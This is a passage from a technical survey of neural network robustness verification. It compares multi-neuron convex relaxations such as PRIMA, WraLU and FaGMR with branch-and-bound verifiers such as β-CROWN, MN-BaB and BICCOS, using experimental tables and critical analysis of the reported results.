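| triples from sets of 100 | linear programs | no | 45 | 99 |
| triples from sets of 100 | linear and mixed-integer | no | 54 | 115 |
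| triples from sets of 100 | linear and mixed-integer | yes, up to 100 neurons | 60 | 189 |

Compared with triangles alone, adding group constraints certified seven more images, narrowing the intervals certified six more, and doing both certified 24 more. This is probably because narrower intervals shrink the octahedra from which PRIMA builds the joint inequalities, and those inequalities help the solver narrow the intervals of later neurons.

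Without narrower intervals, the number of certified images stayed at 28 however Müller and colleagues changed the groups. Larger sets, groups of four and more overlap only made the verifier 2.5 to 10 times slower. Exact hulls also gave 28. On this network, precision therefore depended more on the information that went into the hulls than on their quality. This evidence covers only 100 images and one small network, because the slower settings take too long to test on larger networks.

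The choice of groups matters less than their number. On the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network, Müller and colleagues measured how much the group constraints raised the lower bound on the margin, compared with triangles. A tenth of the usual groups gave 37% of the usual improvement. Random groups did slightly worse than PRIMA's own selection, and PRIMA needed about twice as many random groups to get the same bound. Singh and colleagues had found a similarly small effect in kPoly, which certified 34 of 100 images on MNIST ConvSmall with random groups and 35 with its usual groups.

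### Tanh and sigmoid networks

A sigmoid or tanh neuron is curved over any interval, so it always needs a relaxation. kPoly and OptC2V handle only ReLUs, which left DeepPoly as the main competitor. Müller and colleagues tested both verifiers on 100 MNIST images and ordinarily trained networks, with these numbers certified and seconds per image:

| Network | Neurons | Tanh, DeepPoly | Tanh, PRIMA | Sigmoid, DeepPoly | Sigmoid, PRIMA |
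|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 600 | 38 (0.3) | 61 (73) | 30 (0.3) | 53 (97) |
| 9 × 100 | 900 | 18 (0.4) | 52 (186) | 38 (0.5) | 56 (336) |
| 6 × 200 | 1,200 | 39 (0.6) | 68 (170) | 43 (1.0) | 73 (267) |
| ConvSmall | 3,604 | 16 (0.4) | 30 (28) | 30 (0.5) | 51 (47) |

On sigmoid and tanh networks, PRIMA certified 14 to 34 more images per network than DeepPoly and took roughly 70 to 670 times as long. These gains are as large as those on ReLU networks, but the choice of radii favoured a more precise verifier. Müller and colleagues chose each radius so that DeepPoly would certify fewer than half of the images, which left room for improvement. The radii are also small, from 0.012 to 0.015 for sigmoid networks and from 0.002 to 0.006 for tanh networks. A radius of 0.002 is about half of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Without upper bounds for these networks, it is unclear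 how many of the uncertified images are robust.

PRIMA needs approximate hulls to be practical on tanh and sigmoid networks. Computing the exact hull for a group of three neurons can take minutes, while PRIMA's approximation takes about 10 milliseconds. One image can involve hundreds of such groups, so the exact method would need hours per image.

### Where the time goes

For ReLUs, the difference is as large with groups of four, which take several minutes each with exact hulls and under 50 milliseconds with PRIMA's. But even the 200-fold speed-up per group of three translates into a much smaller one for a whole verification run. Müller and colleagues timed the variants on the 5 × 100 network and 100 images:

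| Hull construction | Narrower intervals | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact, all outputs at once | no | 28 | 133.3 |
| exact, one output at a time | no | 28 | 107.0 |
| approximate, one output at a time | no | 28 | 15.5 |
| exact, all outputs at once | yes | 52 | 313.0 |
| approximate, one output at a time | yes | 55 | 99.8 |

Without interval narrowing, the approximate hulls made the whole run 8.6 times faster. Part of this gain came from the final linear program, which the solver finished eight times faster because it had fewer constraints. With interval narrowing, the run was only about three times faster, since most of the remaining work consists of linear and mixed-integer programs.

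In the second comparison, PRIMA also certified three more images with the looser hulls than with the exact ones. A looser relaxation cannot prove more if the solver has unlimited time, but PRIMA's solver has a time limit. The looser hulls gave it fewer constraints, so it ran out of time less often and found narrower intervals.

Computing the hulls even faster would now save limited time. On the 5 × 100 network, computing the group constraints takes about half of PRIMA's running time when it does not narrow intervals, so a faster hull algorithm could at most double its speed. On the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network, this step takes only 7% of the time. The remaining time goes to the octahedral bounds and, mainly, the linear programming solver. A new hull algorithm can still help if it reduces the solver's workload. For example, *ReLU Hull Approximation* (2024) reports a method that cuts the number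 of constraints passed to PRIMA's solver by up to half.

PRIMA certified more images than the GPU-based verifier β-CROWN on a smaller network, but slightly fewer on a network of 16,634 neurons. Müller and colleagues also attribute this shortfall to PRIMA's CPU-based solver. Some of the same researchers later combined multi-neuron constraints with branching and a GPU-based solver in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022).

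PRIMA is slow even on small networks. Testing it on the 8 × 200 network, which has 1,610 neurons, took 395 seconds for each of 950 correctly classified images, or more than four days of computing in total.

### What neuron counts show

The largest network in the main comparison was one of the easiest to verify. The ResNet has 107,496 neurons, and PRIMA decided every image, taking 1.9 seconds on average. The 8 × 100 network has only 810 neurons, yet PRIMA took 301 seconds per image and left 392 of the 820 images in the upper bound undecided. The ResNet's radius was slightly larger (8/255, or about 0.031, against 0.026), so the radius does not explain the difference.

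Training explains much of this result. According to Müller and colleagues, provable training regularised the ResNet so heavily that even a complete mixed-integer verifier can handle it. That training also reduced accuracy, and the ResNet classifies only 290 of 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The 8 × 100 network gets 947 right on MNIST, which is a much easier dataset.

Multi-neuron constraints made little difference on the ResNet. DeepPoly alone certified 243 images, and everything PRIMA adds to it certified only about five more. The result demonstrates that PRIMA can run on a network of this size, but it is weak evidence about whether joint relaxations stay precise on large networks, because DeepPoly certified almost as many images without them.

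Size still matters when networks have the same kind of training and the same radius. Three pairs in the main table meet this condition:

| Pair | Neurons | Certified share of the upper bound | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100 and 8 × 100 | 510 and 810 | 61% and 52% | 159 and 301 |
| MNIST 5 × 200 and 8 × 200 | 1,010 and 1,610 | 77% and 67% | 224 and 395 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall and ConvBig | 4,852 and 62,464 | 95% and 88% | 16 and 128 |

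In each pair, PRIMA certified a smaller share of the upper bound on the larger network and took longer. The first two pairs differ only in depth, and three more layers reduced the share by about ten percentage points. In the third pair, the larger network has 13 times as many neurons and also differs in depth, but the share fell by only seven points. Depth may therefore reduce the share more per neuron than width does, but three pairs are too few to establish this, and the convolutional networks were adversarially trained.

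The number of unstable neurons would probably predict these results better than the total number of neurons, but Müller and colleagues report only the total and the number of layers for each network.

Their other large network predicts the steering angle of a car. It uses DAVE, an architecture from NVIDIA, and has 107,032 neurons, more than 27 million connections and colour images of 66 × 200 pixels as inputs. Müller and colleagues trained it on adversarial examples from a public driving dataset and tested it on every twentieth test image, about 100 in all. There are no classes here, so PRIMA computes a lower and an upper bound on the angle. The comparison is with GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly:

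| ε | Verifier | Mean error under attack | Certified limit on mean error | Width of certified range | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | GPUPoly | 9.41° | 10.35° | 5.75° | 1.55 |
| 1/255 | PRIMA | 9.41° | 10.17° | 5.30° | 154.2 |
| 2/255 | GPUPoly | 11.46° | 18.35° | 19.63° | 2.41 |
| 2/255 | PRIMA | 11.46° | 17.05° | 17.03° | 239.5 |

These are the published figures; the preprint gives 130.1 seconds for PRIMA at ε = 1/255. At both radii, PRIMA took about 100 times as long as GPUPoly and closed about a fifth of the gap between the certified error and the error under attack. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the radius. At 1/255, PRIMA narrowed the certified range by less than half a degree, while the network's mean error is 7.37° even without perturbation. At 2/255, it narrowed the range by 2.6°, but the remaining 17° is wide for a steering angle.

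Doubling the radius roughly doubled the extra error that the attack caused, from 2.0° to 4.1°, but more than tripled the extra error that PRIMA could not rule out, from 2.8° to 9.7°. The neuron count is the same at both radii, so it cannot explain this loss of precision.

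## Experiments with cheaper hull constructions since PRIMA

The linear programming solver takes up most of PRIMA's running time on larger networks, so a faster hull algorithm helps there mainly if it also gives the solver fewer inequalities. Since PRIMA, researchers have tried to reduce that number by approximating each hull with fewer inequalities and by leaving out groups of neurons that seem unlikely to help.

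### Upper faces from the input inequalities

WraLU, the method in *ReLU Hull Approximation*, only has to compute the upper faces of the hull, which it does by tilting the inequalities that describe the group's inputs. The ReLU is convex, so its linear pieces already lie on the underside of the hull, and the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x require no computation.

WraLU takes one of these inequalities, written as g ≥ 0, and finds the largest β for which g ≥ βy holds at every vertex of the input polytope. This β is the smallest value of g/y among the vertices where y is positive. WraLU does the same with y − x, which is positive where the ReLU is off. It then repeats the step for the next neuron, starting from the resulting inequality.

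The polytope that illustrated PRIMA, |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2 with x₂ ≤ 1.2, shows the procedure at work. Its vertices are (−2, 0), (−0.8, 1.2), (0.8, 1.2), (2, 0) and (0, −2). Take the side 2 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0:

1. The output y₁ is positive at (2, 0) and (0.8, 1.2). The ratios there are 4/2 = 2 and 4/0.8 = 5, so β is 2 and the inequality becomes 2 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2y₁.
2. The output y₂ is positive at (−0.8, 1.2) and (0.8, 1.2). At both, 2 + x₁ + x₂ − 2y₁ is 2.4 and y₂ is 1.2, so β is again 2. The result is 2 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2y₁ + 2y₂.

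This is the joint inequality that PRIMA obtained by computing three hulls. The other three sides of the diamond give the same inequality, and x₂ ≤ 1.2 gives the upper side of the second triangle. These two inequalities and the four lower ones define the exact hull.

WraLU's work for one group grows as d²·n_a·n_v, where d is the number of neurons, n_a the number of input inequalities and n_v the number of vertices, while PRIMA's bound for a single hull contains n_a⁴. But WraLU first needs the list of vertices, and computing it can take exponential time in the number of neurons. The input also grows quickly, since an octahedron for eight neurons has 6,560 inequalities. WraLU therefore still works on small groups and uses PRIMA's rules to choose them.

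WraLU can also miss joint inequalities, because it never uses a negative β. If the inputs satisfy x₁ ≥ −1, x₂ ≥ −1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, the exact hull includes

3y₂ ≤ 2 − x₁ + 2x₂ + y₁

and its mirror image. WraLU finds neither, and what it returns is no tighter than the two separate triangles.

To measure how much precision this costs, the paper compares four constructions on random input polytopes. These are the averages, with volumes relative to the exact hull:

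| Construction | Volume, 3 neurons | Inequalities, 3 neurons | Time, 3 neurons | Inequalities, 4 neurons | Time, 4 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | 1 | 394 | 381 ms | 38,035 | 596 s |
| Separate triangles | 15 | 9 | 0.04 ms | 12 | 0.03 ms |
| PRIMA | 4.1 | 53 | 1.1 ms | 282 | 21 ms |
| WraLU | 2.1 | 39 | 0.36 ms | 80 | 0.76 ms |

The volume comparison overstates WraLU's advantage. PRIMA's algorithm accepts only octahedra, so the experiment first enclosed each random polytope in an octahedron, which added volume unrelated to the hull algorithm. On octahedra from a real network, Müller and colleagues found PRIMA's sets only about 5% larger than the exact hulls, which leaves little room for a tighter approximation. Whether WraLU produces fewer inequalities than PRIMA also depends on the input polytope. When more inequalities described a polytope with the same number of input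 variables, WraLU returned 93 per group of three and PRIMA returned 52.

### WraLU inside a verifier

The paper then replaced PRIMA's hull algorithm with WraLU and left the rest of the verifier in place. Each test used the first 100 images that the network classified correctly. DeepPoly ran first, so the joint constraints mattered only for the images it could not certify. These results are for groups of three, with seconds per image in parentheses:

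| Network | Neurons | DeepPoly | PRIMA | PRIMA with WraLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 fully connected layers | 1,610 | 53 | 58 (18) | 58 (13) |
| MNIST, 2 fully connected layers | 2,058 | 50 | 67 (62) | 74 (56) |
| MNIST, 4 fully connected layers | 4,106 | 30 | 41 (449) | 45 (326) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 48,064 | 43 | 48 (1,197) | 44 (1,227) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, provable training | 62,464 | 48 | 51 (110) | 51 (99) |
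| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 47 | 49 (1,075) | 53 (817) |

On the last network, WraLU certified four more images than PRIMA in 24% less time, but faster hull computation cannot explain the saving. The paper reports that PRIMA spent 255 of its 107,499 seconds on hulls. WraLU reduced this to 170 seconds, but spent 6,643 seconds on the linear programs, against 5,713 for PRIMA. Since these two steps together took longer with WraLU, the 25,770 seconds it saved must have come from other parts of the run, which it was not designed to change.

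On some smaller networks, WraLU produced the expected savings. For a network of 2,058 neurons trained on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, it roughly halved the number of inequalities, the time spent constructing hulls and the time spent solving linear programs.

Numerical errors were a bigger obstacle on large networks. Rounding can make a solver report that a linear program with hundreds of thousands of inequalities is infeasible, and a verifier that accepted this result could declare a false property proved. The experiments counted such cases as failures. One variant of WraLU processes each group's neurons in two orders and keeps both sets of inequalities, which gives tighter hulls. On two of the large convolutional networks, this variant certified no images that DeepPoly had not, though numerical errors affected both results, according to the paper.

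WraLU also made it possible to test groups of five neurons, which PRIMA's implementation does not support. On an MNIST network of only 110 neurons, the number of certified images depended heavily on the groups:

| Neurons per group | Set size | Overlap | Groups | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 6,770 | 58 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 2 | 92,298 | 66 | 18 |
| 5 | 100 | 2 | 31,415 | 71 | 71 |
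| 5 | 100 | 3 | 494,843 | 49 | 1,160 |

Here, larger groups and more overlap raised the count from 58 to 71 but multiplied the running time by 100. They had made no difference in Müller and colleagues' own test on 510 neurons. The last row probably reflects numerical errors, since adding valid inequalities to a linear program cannot loosen its bound.

### Curved activations

WraLU relies on the ReLU's linear pieces, which sigmoid and tanh lack. *WraAct* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) handles these activations by enclosing each one between functions that have two linear pieces each.

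*ReLU Hull Approximation* had already sketched the idea for ELU, an activation that equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones. On the interval [−1, 2], ELU is at least max(x, −0.63) and at most the function that equals 0.63x for negative inputs and x for positive ones. Both bounds have a single kink, like the ReLU, so the same tilting procedure can produce faces for them.

Besides the ReLU, WraAct covers the sigmoid, tanh, GeLU and max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. Ma and colleagues report that WraAct builds hull approximations 400 times as fast as PRIMA's algorithm on average, with half as many inequalities and 150 times the precision. If precision is measured by volume, as it was for WraLU, a factor of 150 for the hull of four neurons, which has eight dimensions, amounts to less than a factor of two per dimension.

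In verification tests on 100 images, WraAct certified over 40 where a single-neuron verifier certified fewer than 10. It certified up to 20 more images than PRIMA, a larger gain over PRIMA than WraLU achieved on any network. This is probably because PRIMA loses more precision on curved activations, which it must first enclose between straight lines. WraAct also handled ResNets with about 22,000 neurons in under a minute per image.

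WraAct can process eight neurons at a time in under ten seconds. WraLU could already handle groups of that size for ReLUs, so WraAct's advance is that it supports more kinds of activation functions. Ten seconds per group would still be far too slow for a network that needs thousands of groups.

*Support Triangle Machine* (Li and Hao, 2025) starts from existing single-neuron bounds. The method splits such a bound into linear parts and extends each part to an inequality that involves several neurons, using a simple geometric structure called a support triangle. Like PRIMA and WraLU, it adds one output at a time, combining the results before moving to the next. Li and Hao prove the construction correct and report that it improves precision while remaining efficient. The method is appealing in practice because a new activation function needs only a single-neuron bound, not its own hull algorithm.

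### Leaving groups out

A verifier can also save time by computing fewer hulls. PRIMA selects groups of neurons by fixed rules, and some of these groups add no precision. Suppose two inputs range over [−1, 1] and [−2, 2], and the octahedron adds only the constraint |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 3. The intervals already imply this constraint, so the group's hull is no tighter than the two neurons' separate triangle relaxations.

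Tang, Zheng and Liu, in *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (2023), try to avoid such groups by estimating the volume of each hull before computing it. For a group of k ReLUs with input octahedron P, the hull's volume lies between

∏ (uᵢ − lᵢ)uᵢ / (2k)! and Vol(P) · ∏ uᵢ,

where [lᵢ, uᵢ] is the input interval of neuron i. The upper estimate holds because the inputs lie in P and each output lies between 0 and uᵢ. Their verifier, FaGMR, goes through the candidate groups for each neuron and drops a group if its lower estimate is at least as large as the upper estimate of one it has kept. If a new group's upper estimate is no larger than the lower estimate of a kept one, the new group replaces all the kept ones.

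A small volume doesn't always mean that a group is useful, because it can result from the neurons' narrow intervals rather than from the octahedron cutting a lot off the box. In Tang and colleagues' example with five neurons, FaGMR keeps six of the ten possible pairs. Four of the six contain the neuron with the narrowest interval, [−0.5, 0.5], and only one contains the neuron with the widest, [−3, 3]. kPoly, by contrast, grouped the neurons with the largest triangles. FaGMR's selection also depends on the order of the candidates. In the same example, it discards the pair of neurons 1 and 3, but would keep it if it processed the pair of neurons 1 and 5 first.

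FaGMR took 11% less time than PRIMA on average. For the 510-neuron MNIST network at a radius of 0.026, the total time for grouping and constraint generation fell from about 6,400 seconds to 3,150, but the time spent solving linear programs fell only from 39,000 seconds to 35,800. The largest saving was on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 11,364 neurons, where FaGMR cut the average number of groups from about 7,000 to 1,100 and the time per image from 408 seconds to 199.

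FaGMR also proved slightly more problems than PRIMA on a few networks, mostly because it used less memory. On an MNIST network of 48,064 neurons, FaGMR certified 926 images, while PRIMA certified 924 and ran out of the machine's 64 GB of memory on two. A version of PRIMA that uses every possible group certified 922 and ran out of memory on four. On the ResNet, that version ran out of memory on more than half of the images.

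These experiments are a weak test of whether dropping groups reduces precision, because the problems were easy. FaGMR solved at least 94% of them on every network in the main comparison with PRIMA. Some of the counts also conflict with the PRIMA paper. On an MNIST network of 810 neurons at a radius of 0.026, Tang and colleagues report that both verifiers certified 911 of 947 correctly classified images. Müller and colleagues tested a network with the same number of neurons at the same radius, also on 947 correctly classified images, and found that at most 820 could be robust because an attack succeeded on the rest. Unless the weights or the scaling of the radius differ, some of the 911 proofs must be wrong. Tang and colleagues plausibly used a smaller effective radius, since PRIMA formed about 37 groups per image on the 510-neuron network in their tests, compared with about 360 for the image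 that Müller and colleagues examined.

### Joint bounds for two or three neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, by Ido Shmuel and Guy Katz, leaves out many more neurons. In each round, the method adds joint bounds for only two or three neurons in the entire network. It chooses them by adapting a rule that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. The rule scores each neuron by estimating how its on and off cases would affect the output bounds, and the method takes the highest-scoring neurons from the highest-scoring layer.

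The method fixes the directions of a few joint inequalities in advance, by adding or subtracting the chosen neurons' single-neuron bounds, and computes only how far each inequality can move inwards. This avoids computing a hull for these neurons. Two neurons allow 4 such combinations, three allow 20, and four would allow 72. For each inequality, the method bounds every on-off case of the chosen neurons separately and keeps the loosest result, so the inequality holds in all cases. It then solves linear programs to narrow the intervals throughout the network, and repeats the procedure for up to ten rounds.

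In one of the paper's small examples, DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, which is too loose to prove that the output is never negative. Eight joint inequalities for two neurons raise the lower bound to 0.1. Adding joint inequalities for the other two unstable neurons doesn't change the bounds.

Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a verifier that searches by case splitting and normally gets its bounds from DeepPoly. They used it only for the initial bounds because repeating it during the search would take too long. On 344 robustness queries with a time limit of 235 minutes, the results were:

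| Initial bounds | Solved | Mean seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 |
| Joint bounds for selected neurons | 301 | 619 |
| Joint bounds for nearly all unstable neurons | 94 | 4,622 |

The selected bounds solved 49% more queries than DeepPoly. Most of the gain came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. For four of the six networks, every query concerned the same MNIST image. The 17% reduction in mean time is harder to interpret because each mean covers a different set of solved queries.

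Using more joint bounds was usually too slow, but it was useful on a network with softmax and multiplication layers. Bounds for nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries at 6,485 seconds per query, while the selected bounds solved 29 at 54 seconds per query.

### Network size and price

The table compares the experiments, with PRIMA's for reference:

| Method | Neurons per group | Activations | Largest network (neurons) | Hardware | Compared with |
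|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMA | 3 or 4 | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | 107,496 | CPU and GPU | kPoly, OptC2V, DeepPoly, β-CROWN |
| WraLU | 3 to 5 | ReLU | 62,464 | 64-core CPU, 100 GB | PRIMA, DeepPoly, α-CROWN |
| WraAct | up to 8 in hull tests | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GeLU, max pooling | about 22,000 | – | PRIMA, a single-neuron verifier |
| FaGMR | 3 | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | 48,064 | 12-core CPU, 64 GB | PRIMA, α,β-CROWN without a GPU |
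| Partial relaxation | 2 or 3 | ReLU variants, sigmoid, softmax and others | 800 | 2-core CPU, 4 GB | Marabou with DeepPoly |

None of the newer methods in the table ran on a larger network than PRIMA did. They mostly made verification with joint constraints faster at sizes PRIMA could already handle, typically cutting running time by 10% to 50% for ReLU networks. FaGMR is a partial exception, because its lower memory use let the verifier finish images on which PRIMA had failed on the same machine. Partial relaxation was tested only on networks of up to 800 neurons. It could in principle scale further, since the number of joint inequalities per round does not grow with the network, but each inequality takes longer to compute on a larger network.

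Except for Tang and colleagues' work, the comparisons also leave out the strongest competitor, α,β-CROWN. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, using branch and bound on GPUs. Tang and colleagues report that FaGMR solved 47% more problems than α,β-CROWN on average across three networks, but they ran α,β-CROWN on a CPU with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. They attribute the gap to α,β-CROWN's single-neuron relaxation, although running it without a GPU could also explain much of the difference.

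The WraLU experiments included α-CROWN without branching, but even this comparison is unreliable. On the 110-neuron MNIST network, plain CROWN certified 3 images and DeepPoly certified 44, although both use the same relaxation. The paper attributes the difference to default settings, such as whether the verifier restricts perturbed pixels to valid brightness values. Shmuel and Katz leave a GPU version of their method and comparisons with PRIMA and β-CROWN to future work.

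## Experiments that compare tighter relaxations with branching

With a few minutes per image, a verifier can compute one tight relaxation of the whole problem, as PRIMA does, or split the problem into thousands of cases and compute a loose bound for each. The first comparisons of the two approaches tested PRIMA against the verifier β-CROWN, and the results depended on the solvers as well as the relaxations. Later verifiers added joint constraints to the branching search. Their ablations, which switch off one part at a time, measure the effect of the constraints more cleanly.

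### Bounding many cases at once

If every path in a search tree splits n neurons, the tree ends in 2ⁿ cases, about a thousand for n = 10 and a billion for n = 30. Real trees are smaller because many cases need fewer splits, but solving a linear program for every case still takes too long.

*Fast and Complete* (2020) replaced the linear programs with the method now known as α-CROWN, which tunes the slope α of each unstable ReLU's lower line by gradient ascent. The steps are matrix operations, so a GPU can process a batch of cases together. The paper reports speed-ups of up to five times over earlier verifiers.

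This first version used only part of the information in a split. When a case fixes a neuron as "on", the verifier can replace its ReLU with y = v. The case also requires v ≥ 0, which rules out some inputs, but α-CROWN does not use this condition. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added it with a multiplier, β.

Suppose that substitution back to two inputs a and b, each in [−1, 1], has given 2a − b as a lower bound on the margin, and that one split requires a − b ≥ 0. α-CROWN minimises 2a − b over the whole box and gets −3, at a = −1 and b = 1. That point does not belong to the case, since a − b is −2 there. β-CROWN subtracts β(a − b), with β ≥ 0. Within the case this term is never negative, so subtracting it can only lower the expression:

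2a − b ≥ 2a − b − β(a − b).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is a, and its minimum over the box is −1. This is the exact minimum for the case, which occurs at a = b = −1.

β-CROWN gives every split neuron its own multiplier and tunes the multipliers together with the slopes. Any non-negative values yield a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed neuron intervals, the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the optimum of the linear program over all triangles and split conditions. The multipliers also expose combinations of splits that no input satisfies, because the bound then grows without limit. *Fast and Complete* still needed a linear programming solver to find such empty cases and so guarantee completeness.

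Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on the three CIFAR-10 networks that De Palma and colleagues had used, with a limit of one hour per property. These are the averages for the smallest network:

| Verifier | Bound for each case | Seconds | Cases | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | triangles, linear programming solver | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Active Set | tighter than triangles, GPU | 382 | 12,005 | 7% |
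| *Fast and Complete* | linear bounds without split conditions, GPU | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR rule | linear bounds with split conditions, GPU | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB rule | the same | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN visited over 40 times as many cases as Active Set and finished sooner. It bounded about 2,250 cases per second, compared with 31 for Active Set and fewer than one for the linear programming solver. Each verifier's developers reported most of the figures, so part of the difference is due to hardware.

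The last two rows differ only in the branching rule. BaBSR uses a formula to estimate how much each split would help. FSB takes the few most promising splits, computes bounds for the resulting cases and picks the best one. This roughly halved the running time.

### PRIMA against β-CROWN

In spring 2021, Müller and colleagues tested PRIMA and an early version of β-CROWN on the same 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, at ε = 2/255. In October, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with later versions of both programs, on the first 200 test images. Misclassified images count as failures in the October figures, so the two sets of counts are not directly comparable.

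| Network | Test | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Empirical upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Mix, 6,244 neurons | spring | 57 of 100 (88 s) | 43 of 100 (220 s) | 69 |
| CNN-B-Adv, 16,634 neurons | spring | 43 of 100 (259 s) | 46 of 100 (234 s) | 83 |
| CNN-A-Mix | October | 37.5% (34 s) | 41.5% (50 s) | 53% |
| CNN-B-Adv | October | 38.0% (344 s) | 46.5% (32 s) | 65% |

β-CROWN came out ahead on the larger network both times, but the smaller network changed sides. In spring, PRIMA certified 83% of the upper bound on CNN-A-Mix and β-CROWN 62%. By October the shares were 71% and 78%. The images and both programs had changed, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

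Neither test isolates the effect of the relaxation. PRIMA solved its linear programs, which take up most of its time, on CPUs, while β-CROWN computed all its bounds on a GPU. In October, PRIMA had one GPU and 20 CPU cores, while β-CROWN had one GPU and one core. A GPU solver might have made PRIMA much faster with the same constraints. Müller and colleagues also point out that a complete verifier can decide any property if it runs long enough, so its count means little unless the running times are similar.

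Wang and colleagues also report that β-CROWN verified more images than PRIMA on small fully connected MNIST networks, such as 699 against 510 of 1,000 on the network with five layers of 100 neurons. For these networks, β-CROWN spent 80% of its time budget on a mixed-integer solver that tightened the neurons' intervals before branching, so the results do not show that branching with loose bounds beats tighter relaxations.

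Branching had a much clearer advantage over the slowest relaxation tested. SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier that runs on a GPU, takes two to three hours per property, or about 5,400 GPU hours for 200 images with ten possible labels each. β-CROWN certified more images on all seven networks, in less than a minute per image. On CNN-B-Adv, SDP-FO certified 32.8% of images.

### Joint constraints inside the search

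MN-BaB, which Ferrari and colleagues published in 2022, removes the mismatch between solvers. It computes PRIMA's group constraints and gives each one a multiplier, γ, as β-CROWN does for splits. While substituting back through a ReLU layer, it first adds the group constraints, then replaces each ReLU's output with its linear bound, and finally adds the split conditions. It tunes α, β and γ together on the GPU without calling a linear programming solver. Like β-CROWN, it is complete for ReLU networks.

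Ferrari and colleagues tested it on residual networks, which have connections that skip some layers. ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B share one design with 10,340 neurons, but the second had stronger regularisation, which makes a network easier to certify. The ablation used 100 CIFAR-10 images, ε = 1/255 and a limit of ten minutes per image:

| Network | Branching rule | Certified without joint constraints | Certified with them |
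|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet6-A | no branching | 30 (0.4 s) | 39 (13 s) |
| ResNet6-A | BaBSR | 42 (247 s) | 47 (213 s) |
| ResNet6-A | BaBSR, adjusted for cost | 46 (219 s) | 48 (203 s) |
| ResNet6-A | ACS, adjusted for cost | – | 55 (171 s) |
| ResNet6-B | no branching | 58 (0.7 s) | 61 (4 s) |
| ResNet6-B | BaBSR | 61 (78 s) | 63 (66 s) |
| ResNet6-B | BaBSR, adjusted for cost | 63 (65 s) | 65 (51 s) |
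| ResNet6-B | ACS, adjusted for cost | – | 67 (38 s) |

On ResNet6-A, joint constraints increased the number of certified images by nine without branching, by five with ordinary branching, and by two when the branching rule also accounted for how long each split would take to process. The two techniques evidently remove some of the same error. The largest further gain came from ACS, a branching rule that scores neurons by how strongly the active joint constraints depend on them. ACS needs the multipliers γ, so this gain is an indirect benefit of the joint constraints. The paper reports 20% more certified images, but this figure compares 55 with 46 and includes the effect of ACS. When both methods use BaBSR, the increase is 12%.

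The constraints cut the number of cases needed for the same bound by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but reduced the mean time on ResNet6-A by only 14% under BaBSR. Each case took longer, and images that reached the time limit with or without the constraints dominate the mean. On some hard properties, the search without joint constraints and ACS took up to 33 times as long as the search with both.

MN-BaB certified more images than β-CROWN on two of three networks: 55 versus 52 on ResNet6-A, and 23 versus 18 on a deeper network with 11,364 neurons, where the empirical upper bound was 70. Both methods certified 67 images on ResNet6-B. On a small network, MNIST ConvSmall with 3,604 neurons, MN-BaB certified 71.0% of images, while PRIMA's constraints combined with a mixed-integer program certified 73.2%, which was every image that had survived the attack.

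MN-BaB, published four years before the 2026 paper by Mao and colleagues, is a branch-and-bound method that takes its bounds from multi-neuron relaxations. It is therefore a counterexample to their remark that existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations, though the remark is true of β-CROWN. MN-BaB also gives some experimental support for their theory of partition complexity, in which tighter relaxations need fewer pieces. The support is limited because MN-BaB uses PRIMA's small groups of neurons, not the exact hull of a whole layer.

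### Cuts from a solver and cuts from the search tree

PRIMA's constraints relate neurons within a layer. Integer-programming solvers can derive cutting planes that relate neurons in any layers and can also include the variables that record whether each ReLU is on (1) or off (0). *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that such a solver sometimes quickly solved problems on which the best GPU verifiers timed out, in some cases without branching.

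The GCP-CROWN verifier uses the solver only to generate cuts. The solver runs on the CPU with its own branching switched off, while the GPU searches the tree. Each cut is an upper bound on a weighted sum of neuron inputs, neuron outputs and on–off variables. GCP-CROWN gives the cut a multiplier and includes it in bound propagation, so the GPU can use it without solving a linear program. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to decide every problem in the oval20 benchmark, and it took under five seconds per problem on average.

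This works only while the solver can handle the network. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) reports that on networks with 5.4 million to over 30 million parameters, the solver CPLEX could not finish even the initial linear program within 200 seconds, so it never began to generate cuts.

Their own method, BICCOS, takes cuts from the search tree instead. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any remaining counterexample must then have at least one of them on. With z for the on–off variables, this gives

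z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

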